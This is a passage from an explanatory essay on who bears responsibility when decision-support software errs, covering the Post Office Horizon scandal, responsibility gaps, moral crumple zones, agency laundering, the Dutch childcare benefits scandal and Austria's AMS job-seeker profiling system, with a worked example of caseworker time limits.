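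Subpostmasters could not easily refuse, complain or resign either. The Post Office ended Bates's contract while he was challenging Horizon's accuracy, and he believes that was the reason. It suspended Mrs Stubbs, who had 27 years' experience, and locked her out of her branch. Both the older and newer subpostmaster contracts allowed the Post Office to stop paying subpostmasters during a suspension, and the newer one could also make them bear the cost of keeping the branch open. Resigning was much harder for a subpostmaster than for the caseworker, because a subpostmaster might have spent tens of thousands of pounds on premises and neither contract offered compensation for losing the post.

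### The 2019 judgments

In March 2019 Fraser struck down the newer contract's clause on losses, which could cost subpostmasters unlimited sums for something "entirely out of their control". The subpostmasters had signed the contract, and the Post Office had urged them to take legal advice first. Fraser agreed that their signatures were enough to show that they had notice of the clause. But he still found it unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, partly because the Post Office allowed no negotiation and the two sides were "almost uniquely unequal".

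Fraser accepted that subpostmasters should answer for their assistants, because that placed the risk on whoever could best observe what the assistants did. By the same reasoning, the risk of software faults belongs with the Post Office and Fujitsu. Fraser did not draw this parallel when discussing assistants, but the duties he read into the contracts come close to allocating the risk this way. *Common Issues Judgment*, the Post Office's summary for postmasters, lists them. The Post Office must provide a system that is reasonably fit for purpose and look for the causes of any apparent shortfall. It must not conceal known bugs or its ability to alter branch data remotely. It may not demand money until it has established that the loss is genuine and has fairly investigated whether the postmaster is responsible. Postmasters remain liable for their own carelessness.

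In their *Initial Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*, the Post Office's lawyers called Fraser's approach "astonishing" and strongly recommended an appeal, but the Court of Appeal refused permission.

Fraser decided all this before he ruled on whether Horizon was faulty, so the March judgment did not depend on proof that the software had gone wrong. It would have been unreasonable to make subpostmasters carry the risk even if Horizon had turned out to be reliable. In December 2019, in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, Fraser found that the system contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts.

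The two judgments support the argument from control where people have no good way to check a system and no power to correct it, but they have less bearing on the caseworker. A subpostmaster had no recommendation to override, because the Post Office treated Horizon's figure as the account itself, so he controlled neither the tool nor the decision. He was in Ben's position, or in Carla's if he was sure that the figure was wrong. The caseworker can override the score, and if she also has the payslips and the time to read them, the Horizon judgments do not excuse her.

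### What the inquiry has reported

The judgments settled who had to pay under the contracts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has since begun to establish who knew about the faults. In July 2025 it concluded that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show losses that did not exist, and that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this about the original version. Subpostmasters started complaining almost as soon as they had the system, but the Post Office insisted that the data was accurate and, until 2013, relied on it in prosecutions in England and Wales. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and acquitted probably only about 7.5% of those on trial. Many thousands more had to answer for losses that were not real. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral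 crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system over which they had little control.

"Should have known" is a finding of culpable ignorance, and here it applies to people in the organisation that chose the system. It could also apply to more junior employees who demanded money from subpostmasters or prepared the prosecutions. They probably could not read Horizon's code any better than the subpostmasters could, but those who kept hearing the same complaint from different branches had good reason to ask about it, and never having seen the code would not excuse them for failing to ask.

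The inquiry has put recordings and transcripts of its public hearings online, but it has not yet published the volumes in which Williams will explain the evidence on who knew what. The first volume mainly covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes would appear together and were still some months away. He had sent warning letters to those he proposed to criticise in two of those volumes. Williams cannot by law determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. The police are investigating separately and were focusing on 15 suspects at the end of November 2026, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

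Compensation for the Post Office scandal has come faster than blame. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) put the total at about £1.7 billion for more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September. The state owns the Post Office, so most of this money comes from taxpayers, who had even less control over Horizon than the subpostmasters did.

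## Responsibility that nobody bears and responsibility that the wrong person bears

The Post Office made subpostmasters pay for faults they could not see or repair, and most of the people who could have acted on those faults have yet to be held responsible for them. After other failures, nobody is held responsible, sometimes because nobody was at fault and sometimes because nobody can work out who was. Scholars have five names for these situations, which are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

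### Machines that learn on the job

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from ordinary machines. The maker lets the buyer know what a machine will do, through a manual or common understanding, and so hands over control of it. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

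Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it has left the factory. He imagines lifts in an office tower that adjust themselves to the traffic in the building. An executive waits for half an hour on the 34th floor and misses a meeting, costing his firm a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since they were installed. They learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable, and a proof that they will perform well in the long run does not rule out a particular long wait. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does, and he thinks that society must find a way to deal with this because it will not give up the machines.

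Little of this applies to the man from the warehouse. The unreadable code in his records was an ordinary omission that a test would have revealed. Matthias was also thinking of machines that work without a competent person beside them. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist. He mentions having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses this remedy in a footnote because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available.

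Decision support is the arrangement he dismissed. If a responsibility gap opens there, it opens because the person at the screen cannot really check the result, and we can then ask who put her in that position.

### Nobody's job, and everybody's

A responsibility vacuum, a term from Adensamer and colleagues, is a duty that an organisation has assigned to nobody, or not clearly to anybody. Suppose the vendor assumes that the employment office will check whether all records load properly, the office assumes that the vendor has done so, and no contract or job description mentions the task. Either of them could have done it. A manager could quickly fill this vacuum by assigning the task to someone, whereas Matthias's lifts would be just as unpredictable however carefully the building's owner divided up the work.

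Outsiders can struggle to tell who contributed what, even when everybody had a clear job and did it reasonably well. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In the employment office, for example, a developer might have left out rare codes because the specification allowed it. The project manager cut a week of testing to meet the launch date, and the agency head approved the launch after reading that all the tests had gone well. Each step was small and more or less defensible, but together they made a man lose his place on a course.

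Adensamer and colleagues distinguish the problem of many hands, in which a group can be held responsible but the responsibility cannot be divided among its members, from a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody is responsible for a particular task. Thompson argued that even when many hands are involved, officials remain personally responsible for what they contributed unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He objected both to blaming whoever is at the top and to blaming only the collective.

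### Flight 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's two main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The computers on the plane, an Airbus A330, normally override any move by the pilots that would make it stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

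Over the ocean, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot and the stall protection switched off. One of the junior pilots pulled his stick back, perhaps by instinct, and the plane climbed and stalled. Recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down, but at one point one pilot was pushing his stick forward while the other was pulling his back. Neither knew it, because the controls gave no physical sign of the other's movements.

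The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right move, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators reported in 2012 that several things had contributed to the crash, including the system's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, communication and responses. American news outlets mostly singled out the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem on this model and was beginning to replace the tubes.

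Elish also finds reasons for this that predate the crash. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying is automated. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself is the problem, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

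Elish relies on a handful of news reports to show that blame moved to the pilots, and she writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability. The pilots were not blameless either, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and the time to recover from the stall. An operator in a crumple zone may well have made a mistake, but is also blamed for other people's mistakes.

The French courts have since moved much of the blame back to the companies. In 2023 a court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. The Paris appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The presiding judge criticised the lower court for ignoring the causal chain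 in which the pilots had acted, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reported.

The case against Air France was that it had not trained crews for iced-up sensors, and the case against Airbus was that it had not warned airlines urgently enough. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) adds that the agency's own investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002.

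The appeal court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". If this means the pilots contributed nothing, it is hard to reconcile with what the investigators found. Both companies said they would appeal. It took 17 years for a court to convict the organisations that chose the sensors and the training.

Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated to the technician that the patient had received no dose. The New York Times blamed a computer mistake, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technician could not have known that anything was wrong.

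Wrong refusals at an employment office also come to light slowly, if at all. But the caseworker is in a worse position than the technician, because her name is on the letter from the first day and everybody assumes she could have decided otherwise.

### A committee to hide behind

Sometimes a person arranges for the blame to go elsewhere. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without facing the colleagues who teach it. He appoints a committee of people he knows to be against the subject, and when the complaints arrive he replies that it was the committee's decision. By analogy with money laundering, Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. A person or organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

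1. It is morally responsible for some area.
2. It gives another person, process or machine a causal part in what happens there.
3. It presents that other party as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. By doing so, it hides how far it caused the results itself.
5. It therefore fails to account properly for things it is responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A head of department who believes in democracy might appoint a committee even though he can guess how it will vote. He only has to explain why he let a committee decide, and he can do so truthfully.

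One of their real cases is the Houston school district, which used a statistical system called EVAAS to judge teachers by their pupils' test results. The district dismissed teachers whom the system rated as ineffective, and defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. EVAAS may have been reliable, but most studies find that a teacher has only a marginal effect on such results, as the American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014. The reason the district gave the dismissed teachers was therefore probably wrong. The district explained the merits of the system, but not why it chose to dismiss people on that basis.

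Rubel and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin's courts are not at fault. Judges there may see a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. When a defendant, Loomis, challenged his sentence, the state's supreme court ruled that judges must have independent reasons for a sentence and may not use the score to decide whether or how long to imprison somebody. This rule offers limited reassurance. Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge may have come up with his reasons to fit the score, and a reader of the judgment could hardly tell.

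Laundering can use people as well as machines. Suppose the head of the employment office answers every complaint by saying that caseworkers decide and that the score is only advice, but allows them four minutes per file. She is using her caseworkers much as the head of department used his committee. Her laundering shifts the blame onto them, which puts them in a moral crumple zone. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether a person can launder without meaning to.

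| | Who had control | Who has to answer | Who escapes | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody had enough | Nobody can fairly be asked to | Nobody who deserves blame | The machine, because it keeps learning |
| Responsibility vacuum | Anyone who could have done or assigned the task | Nobody, or whoever is nearest | Whoever should have assigned it | The organisation |
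| Many hands | Many people, each over a small part | The whole body, its head, or nobody | Contributors whose share is unclear | The organisation |
| Moral crumple zone | Mostly designers, managers and regulators | The operator | Those designers, managers and regulators | The design of the system and public attitudes, with or without intention |
| Agency laundering | Whoever brought in the process | The process, or the people who run it | Whoever brought it in | That person's conduct, usually intentional |

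### Whether responsibility gaps exist

Some philosophers deny that there are any responsibility gaps, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). As John Danaher summarises it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Tigard argues that if we can trace the harm to a responsible human, that person should answer for it and there is no gap. If we cannot, it would not be fitting to blame anyone, so it was a mistake to demand that somebody answer for the harm, and there is still no gap.

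In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that either nobody is to blame for the harm, or the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, this depends on whether those people kept the machine's risks to a morally acceptable level.

Peter Königs is a different kind of sceptic. According to Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Königs grants that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these gaps are necessarily a problem. He therefore does not have to find a responsible person behind every harm.

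Tigard's argument is more doubtful in the half about untraceable harm. Matthias agrees that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. Matthias thinks learning machines are different because our usual ways of assigning responsibility for them would offend our sense of justice. Tigard could reply that a sense of injustice does not prove that anybody owes an answer, since people also get angry about harm caused by the weather.

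Harm from a learning system differs from harm caused by the weather because an agency chose to install the system, knowing that it would sometimes be wrong about people who had no say in the matter. Those people can reasonably ask the agency why it took that risk with them and ask it to repair the damage, even if nobody was careless.

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), agree with Tigard that a lack of knowledge and control cannot be the whole problem, because every day people hold one another responsible for things they knew little about and barely controlled. They object that he does not explain what justifies this practice. They justify it by arguing that people become more responsible when others hold them responsible. This seems a good reason to question adopters even about faults that were hard to foresee, because they may then test the next system more carefully.

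Champagne objects mainly to Königs's wording. He thinks a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that sometimes nobody is to blame, and that this is fine. Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps, because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices. A hospital with one organ and two dying patients might be glad of that relief, but a minister would find it equally convenient for choices that are not tragic.

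### Too much blame at the counter, too little upstairs

This dispute matters less for decision support than one might expect. Several people at the employment office had a fair chance to notice the missing code before the launch, so they can answer for it. Blame is misallocated here, not missing, because the caseworker gets too much of it and they get too little. Herman Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), proposes replacing the idea of a gap with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The second fits the caseworker well, since she answers for a score that other people control.

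A practical way to tell a misallocation from a gap is to ask whether better documentation would help. If the office had noted who decided which records to test and who approved the launch, a forum could question those people and judge what they did. But if Matthias is right about the lifts, better documentation would not show who was at fault for the half-hour wait on the 34th floor.

Blaming the agency head instead of the caseworker is not always fair. She may have paid for a sensible test that missed the fault, or inherited the system from somebody who has since retired. If a forum blames her merely because she is in charge, she is as much a scapegoat as the caseworker. If she is not at fault, there may be nobody to blame, but the agency still owes the man his place on the course. Blaming the agency head also does not excuse a clerk who knowingly signs a false letter.

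*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that organisations should be liable for the AI systems they deploy, because they decide whether to use a system and how much authority to give it. But unless an organisation has settled beforehand how it will answer for what the system does, liability mostly takes effect after the harm, by which time the caseworker may already have taken the blame.

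### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, paid it in advance and reclaimed it if the claim turned out to be wrong. For years the office demanded back a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their own, much smaller, share of the costs. It wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Some owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

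From 2013 the office automated part of the process with a model that scored applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning black box and reports that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

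People chose nationality as an indicator and designed a manual check in which the checker did not know what to look for. Because they could have done otherwise in both cases, there seems to be no responsibility gap here, even though the model was self-learning and the official could not see its reasons.

Much of the harm had little to do with the model. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a missing receipt could leave a family with a ruinous debt. The rule came from a strict reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. The best-known group of cases began when an anti-fraud team became suspicious of a childminding agency. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of the agency's clients as a group, and in 2017 the national ombudsman condemned its treatment of 232 of these families.

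By then Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, had objected internally. In a March 2017 memo, she wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly towards the agency's clients and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the first of these parents received compensation only at the end of 2019. Palmen was roughly in the position of Carla, the clerk who knew that a score was wrong but had no authority to change it, except that Palmen put her objection in writing. The officials who checked high-scoring applications were closer to Ben, who found nothing odd in the file. Managers who had read the memo could no longer claim that they were unaware of the problem.

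A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It blamed the benefits office and the cabinet, but also parliament, for passing a law with too little room for hardship, and the administrative courts, for upholding the harsh reading of it. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), again found fault with all three branches of the state. Both reports were probably right, but they show how hard the problem of many hands is to escape, because an official who reads that the whole state has failed need not feel personally blamed.

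There was also something of a responsibility vacuum. The ministry of social affairs was in charge of the childcare law and the ministry of finance carried it out, so each could regard the families' troubles as the other's responsibility.

In this case, the people in the moral crumple zone were mainly the parents. The office treated their paperwork errors as fraud, and sometimes treated them as fraudsters on suspicion alone. Elish already applies her term to people other than operators. She suggests that drivers who rear-ended Google's self-driving test cars may have been blamed for collisions that the cars' unexpected caution helped cause.

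Evidence of agency laundering is weaker. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out almost completely, which kept them from demanding an account. But this was concealment, which doesn't require an algorithm. Evidence of laundering would have to show that the office used the model or the manual check to disguise its own part in the decisions.

The consequences were mostly political and fell mostly on people at the top. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet followed in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in that election, and he led the next government. Also in January 2021, public prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million at the end of 2021,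 so one part of the state paid another. Parents whom the state recognises as victims are each entitled to at least €30,000. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating them.

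## What decision support asks of front-line staff

When software takes over part of an assessment, staff often get new work. They handle more cases, check the output, make up for what the model omits, explain the result to the affected person, and give reasons if they depart from it. For example, the Dutch officials who checked high-scoring benefit applications had to look for mistakes without knowing why the model had picked those files.

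Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), described nearly all of this in writing while it prepared AMAS, a profiling system better known as the "AMS algorithm".

### Austria's three groups

AMS announced AMAS in October 2018. The system uses the records of earlier clients to estimate how likely a job seeker is to find work without a wage subsidy. Its inputs include age, gender, citizenship, education, health, the local labour market and employment over the previous four years. It then assigns the person to a group.

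| Group | Estimated chance of unsubsidised work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High (A) | At least 66% for three months' work within the next seven months | Little counselling, no long courses |
| Middle (B) | Everybody else | Closer counselling and most of the training money |
| Low (C) | Below 25% for six months' work within the next 24 months | Counselling by an outside organisation, fewer expensive programmes |

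The staff training slides *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, by AMS official Judit Marte-Huainigg (2020), list a few fixed rules that take precedence over the calculation. For example, adults with a promise of a job go into the high group, and nobody under 25 goes into the low one.

AMS wanted to use the system to spend its money more efficiently. It had found that expensive programmes did little for people with very good or very poor prospects, so it wanted to spend the money on those in between. The labour ministry later hoped that the system would also save on staff. AMS denied that it was abandoning the low group. In a letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, AMS (2019) wrote that the outside organisations would counsel people at least twice as intensively as its own offices did.

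Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, analysed documents about AMAS from December 2017 to August 2019, including papers by its developer, Synthesis, and AMS's answers to oversight bodies. They did not observe routine use or interview caseworkers about AMAS, because it was in a test phase and AMS had not yet settled how caseworkers would work with it. AMS planned to start nationwide use in July 2020 but postponed it because of the coronavirus crisis (AMS, 2020). The data protection authority then stopped the system, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The documents therefore show what AMS expected of its caseworkers, but not how they would have coped.

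### More cases, and a check on each

AMS wanted its caseworkers to establish a client's starting position quickly. The ministry wanted good counselling from fewer resources, although Austrian caseworkers already had heavy workloads and short appointments. Faster work is a reasonable aim if the computer does part of the job, and some staff notice that the work goes faster. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used such systems in healthcare, finance and management. One bank branch manager said that the system did the old work much faster and in larger quantities. He also said that it left staff not knowing what was going on, which they needed to know to help customers.

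Staff who know little about how a score is produced are still expected to check it. AMS called the score a "second opinion", as did the government in an answer to the Austrian Parliament. Caseworkers were supposed to question the score, discuss it with the client and correct it if necessary. Even Synthesis warned that the score must not become the first opinion.

Checking can mean looking for wrong data. Marte-Huainigg told staff to enter data carefully because an outdated promise of a job, for instance, would distort the forecast. The unreadable code in the warehouse worker's records is this kind of mistake, and a caseworker with his payslips could find it.

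A forecast can also be wrong when all the data are right. According to AMS, up to 15 of every 100 people whom the model places in the low group at the start of their unemployment do find six months' work within two years. The caseworker has no document that shows which people these are, and the model has already used most of what her records contain. She may have a hunch about a particular client, but she can't show that the forecast is wrong as she can show that a code is missing. For this reason, Allhutter and colleagues doubted that AMS's plan to teach caseworkers about error rates would help them much.

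A little training might make staff worse at checking a system's output. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a study of clinical decision support in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too heavily, more so than novices or experts.

An on-screen explanation does not guarantee that staff will check the advice better. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that advises on shift plans. Participants welcomed the explanations, and several said these made them more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations did not change how many suggestions participants accepted or make them more confident in their decisions. Three participants missed the explanations altogether. Eye-tracking showed that the explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan itself.

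Staff also need different explanations depending on their experience. A radiologist told Lee and colleagues that he wanted the system to warn him when a scan was a type it handled badly. Experts like him preferred short signals, while less experienced workers needed the reasoning spelled out, but the systems in the study gave everyone the same explanations.

### What the model leaves out

AMAS does not measure motivation or soft skills, which AMS considered hard to capture in data, and it records much else crudely. It records a health impairment only as present or absent, and classes every occupation as either production or services. The training slides include the example of a 42-year-old electrical technician in Salzburg with a higher education. The model represents him as a man aged 30 to 49 in a production job, without health problems or caring duties, who worked less than 75% of the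 previous four years. It estimates that he has a 36% chance of six months' work within two years and puts him in the middle group.

AMS expected the caseworker to consider what the model left out, including how hard the technician was looking for work, how he came across and whom he knew, and to change his group if the score seemed wrong. Allhutter and colleagues call this the role of a "social corrective". They argue that it helped AMS defend a system with admitted weaknesses, because caseworkers were supposed to correct for whatever the model missed.

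In one respect this is good practice. A caseworker who has talked to the technician for half an hour knows things that no database holds, and it would be foolish to stop her using them. But learning about a person, unlike checking a record against a payslip, is never finished, so the role makes her responsible for an endless list of omissions.

Front-line staff also need a way to enter what they learn. Two bankers interviewed by Lee and colleagues described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the automated refusals did not reflect these circumstances, but the software gave the bankers little opportunity to add them.

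### Answering for the score across the desk

Before AMAS, a caseworker who thought a client had poor job prospects could keep that to herself, but the new strategy required her to discuss his prospects with him. AMS planned for her to tell him which group the system had put him in, which factors had affected this most and, if she disagreed with the classification, why.

AMS, Austria's public employment service, wrote a script for advisers to use when clients ask about their ratings, *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, dated December 2019. If a client asks why the adviser rates his chances so low, she is to say that the rating is the result of a calculation, not her personal assessment. If he asks whether it can change, she is to say that her own assessment always counts for more than the computer's. Both answers are accurate, because the computer calculated the rating and the adviser can change it. A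 client who hears both will probably want to know why she hasn't changed it, and the script does not help her answer that.

The script also lets her name the two criteria that most influenced the client's rating. But Marte-Huainigg told staff that the characteristics on their screen were merely conspicuous and did not cause the rating. About 30% of clients would have no such text, because AMS supplied it only where the employment record was complete. These clients were young people, recent immigrants and people with patchy careers. Temp workers could easily fall into the last group, so a caseworker might have no explanation to give the clients whose scores most needed one.

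Clients might also accuse the system of discrimination, since being a woman or over 50 lowered the score in many cases. The caseworker was expected to reply that the model only reflected discrimination in the labour market. Allhutter and colleagues dispute that position, but the caseworker had to defend it in person, even though she had no part in choosing the variables.

Lee and colleagues found the same burden among bank staff who told customers whether an automated system had approved their loans. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only say that he didn't know why and was sorry. The bankers mostly wanted something they could tell customers, such as what they would have to change to get a different answer.

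Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied loan consultants in a similar position. They interviewed 60 consultants in 2019, according to a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. The consultants could neither change nor reject the system's decision, but had to give the customer a plausible justification for it. Both groups of bank staff had less authority than an AMS caseworker. Strictly speaking, their systems go beyond decision support, because no person formally made the decision. The caseworker can at least change a rating she cannot explain, but if she has no time to do so, her conversation with the client will be much like the ones bank staff have with customers.

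Explaining a system's decisions takes up staff time even when the decisions are right. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean shared-ride service whose software chooses the route. A detour can be best for the passengers as a group and still annoy one who is running late. Drivers watched the mirror for signs of trouble, apologised for delays they had not caused, and made up plausible reasons for routes nobody had explained to them. One admitted to speeding to make up lost time. The company's records showed the route and the passengers' ratings of the driver, but none of this work.

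People direct their questions and anger at whoever is in front of them, whether on a minibus or in an employment office, and a manager who counts closed files won't see how much time the answers took. But the two settings differ, and a sample of 16 drivers at one company can't show how common this work is among front-line staff.

### Reasons for saying no

In AMAS, a caseworker who accepted the group the computer assigned to a client did not have to justify it. To change the group, she used a separate field where she could enter her own rating and her reasons, and she was also supposed to explain the change to the client. AMS promised caseworkers guidelines on when a different rating was appropriate.

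If a caseworker wanted to move someone down into the low group, an outside contractor first had to reassess the person's prospects with standard tests and interviews. AMS called this a *Perspektivencheck* (a check of prospects), and its result could override the caseworker's view. AMS had a good reason for the extra step, which would protect job seekers from being written off by a pessimistic caseworker. When AMS compared an early version of the model with caseworkers' estimates, the two agreed in three out of four cases, and the caseworkers were slightly more pessimistic overall.

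Written reasons are also useful because the affected person can contest them and an evaluator can look for patterns in them. But staff have to give them only when they disagree with the system, even though an unexamined acceptance may be just as wrong as a hasty override. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team could depart from the system's recommendation, but "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

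AMS's performance targets for 2020 also used only the group that the computer had calculated, even when a caseworker had overridden it. The target for successful training covered only the middle group. If a caseworker moved a woman up from the low group and found her a course that led to a job, her success would apparently not have counted towards the target.

### Which demands conflict

Speed conflicts with all the other demands because each of them takes time. Allhutter and colleagues found this conflict in AMS's plans. Caseworkers were to save time by following the score, but also to discuss, correct and sometimes overrule it, which would make appointments longer than before.

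The caseworker has to present the score as objective while treating it as fallible. Explaining it convincingly to the client makes it look odder when she departs from it, but openly doubting it makes it harder to justify a refusal based on it.

However, checking and explaining can help each other. If the caseworker tells the man from the warehouse that the system lists him as unemployed for two years, he will correct her at once. Talking to him is the easiest check available, but it works only if it happens before she decides and the screen shows her what the system counted. An office that cuts the conversation to save time therefore loses part of the check as well as the explanation.

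### Forty cases in a day

An invented example shows how tightly time limits a conscientious caseworker. She has 40 cases and a working day of 480 minutes. Accepting a recommendation takes 8 minutes, a full check adds 7, and an override adds 10 more. The system is wrong in 10% of cases, or four of today's 40. A full check always finds an error, but she can't tell beforehand which files to check.

Accepting all 40 recommendations would take her 320 minutes, leaving 160 for checks and overrides. A check takes 7 minutes, and one in ten leads to a 10-minute override, so each check takes an average of 8 minutes including overrides. She can check 20 cases and will catch two of the four errors on an average day, but she signs all 40 letters and answers for all four errors. Checking every case and correcting every error would take her 640 minutes, or 10 hours and 40 minutes without a break.

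The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Cases she can check | Errors she catches on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 2 of 4 |
| An override takes no extra time | About 23 of 40 | 2.3 of 4 |
| The system is wrong in 5% of cases | About 21 of 40 | 1.1 of 2 |
| A full check adds 3 minutes instead of 7 | 40 of 40 | 4 of 4 |
| She has 30 cases | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 |
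| She has 50 cases | 10 of 50 | 1 of 5 |

Ten more cases a day halve the number of checks a staff member can make, and ten fewer let her check every case. Quicker checks help as much as fewer cases, so it is worth putting the payslips next to the score. A more accurate system leaves fewer mistakes in total, but she still misses about half of those the system makes.

Making overrides quicker saves a front-line worker little time overall, because she seldom needs one. It may still change her behaviour. Accepting a file unread takes her 8 minutes and correcting one takes 25, so every mistake she finds puts her further behind.

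RAND reports that holding people accountable for accuracy can reduce automation bias, but it would not give this caseworker more time, and she already spends every spare minute on checks. She leaves some files unread because she has no time for them, whereas Anna, the clerk who signed without opening the file, could have read it.

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic, and they have opposite effects on the number of errors caught. A full check won't always find the error, particularly if the data are right and only the forecast is wrong. But an experienced caseworker doesn't choose files at random. The call workers who screened reports of child maltreatment could often tell which scores looked odd, and a caseworker with that skill would catch more than two errors in 20 checks. The warning the radiologist wanted would also help, by directing her to the doubtful cases.

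An employer could replace the invented numbers with real ones by timing its own staff. In a column for *Professional Security*, Bruno Bossola, co-founder of the software company Meterian, suggests that managers give an AI-written summary with a plausible omission to whoever covers for the usual reviewer, and time how long that person takes to investigate it with the records normally available. If checking takes longer than the staff have, he would give the system a smaller role until they can keep up. This is one software executive's opinion, but the test takes little effort, and a business case that counts the minutes saved should also count the minutes spent checking.

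### Support that does save work

Some systems do lighten work or improve decisions. AMAS might have helped by alerting caseworkers when a client's chances were getting worse, so that they could step in before the client had been out of work for years. It might also have corrected some of the caseworkers' pessimism. The model's predictions matched caseworkers' estimates in three cases out of four. AMS took the comparison as a point in the model's favour, though Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may just have been more cautious. The comparison does not show which were right when they differed.

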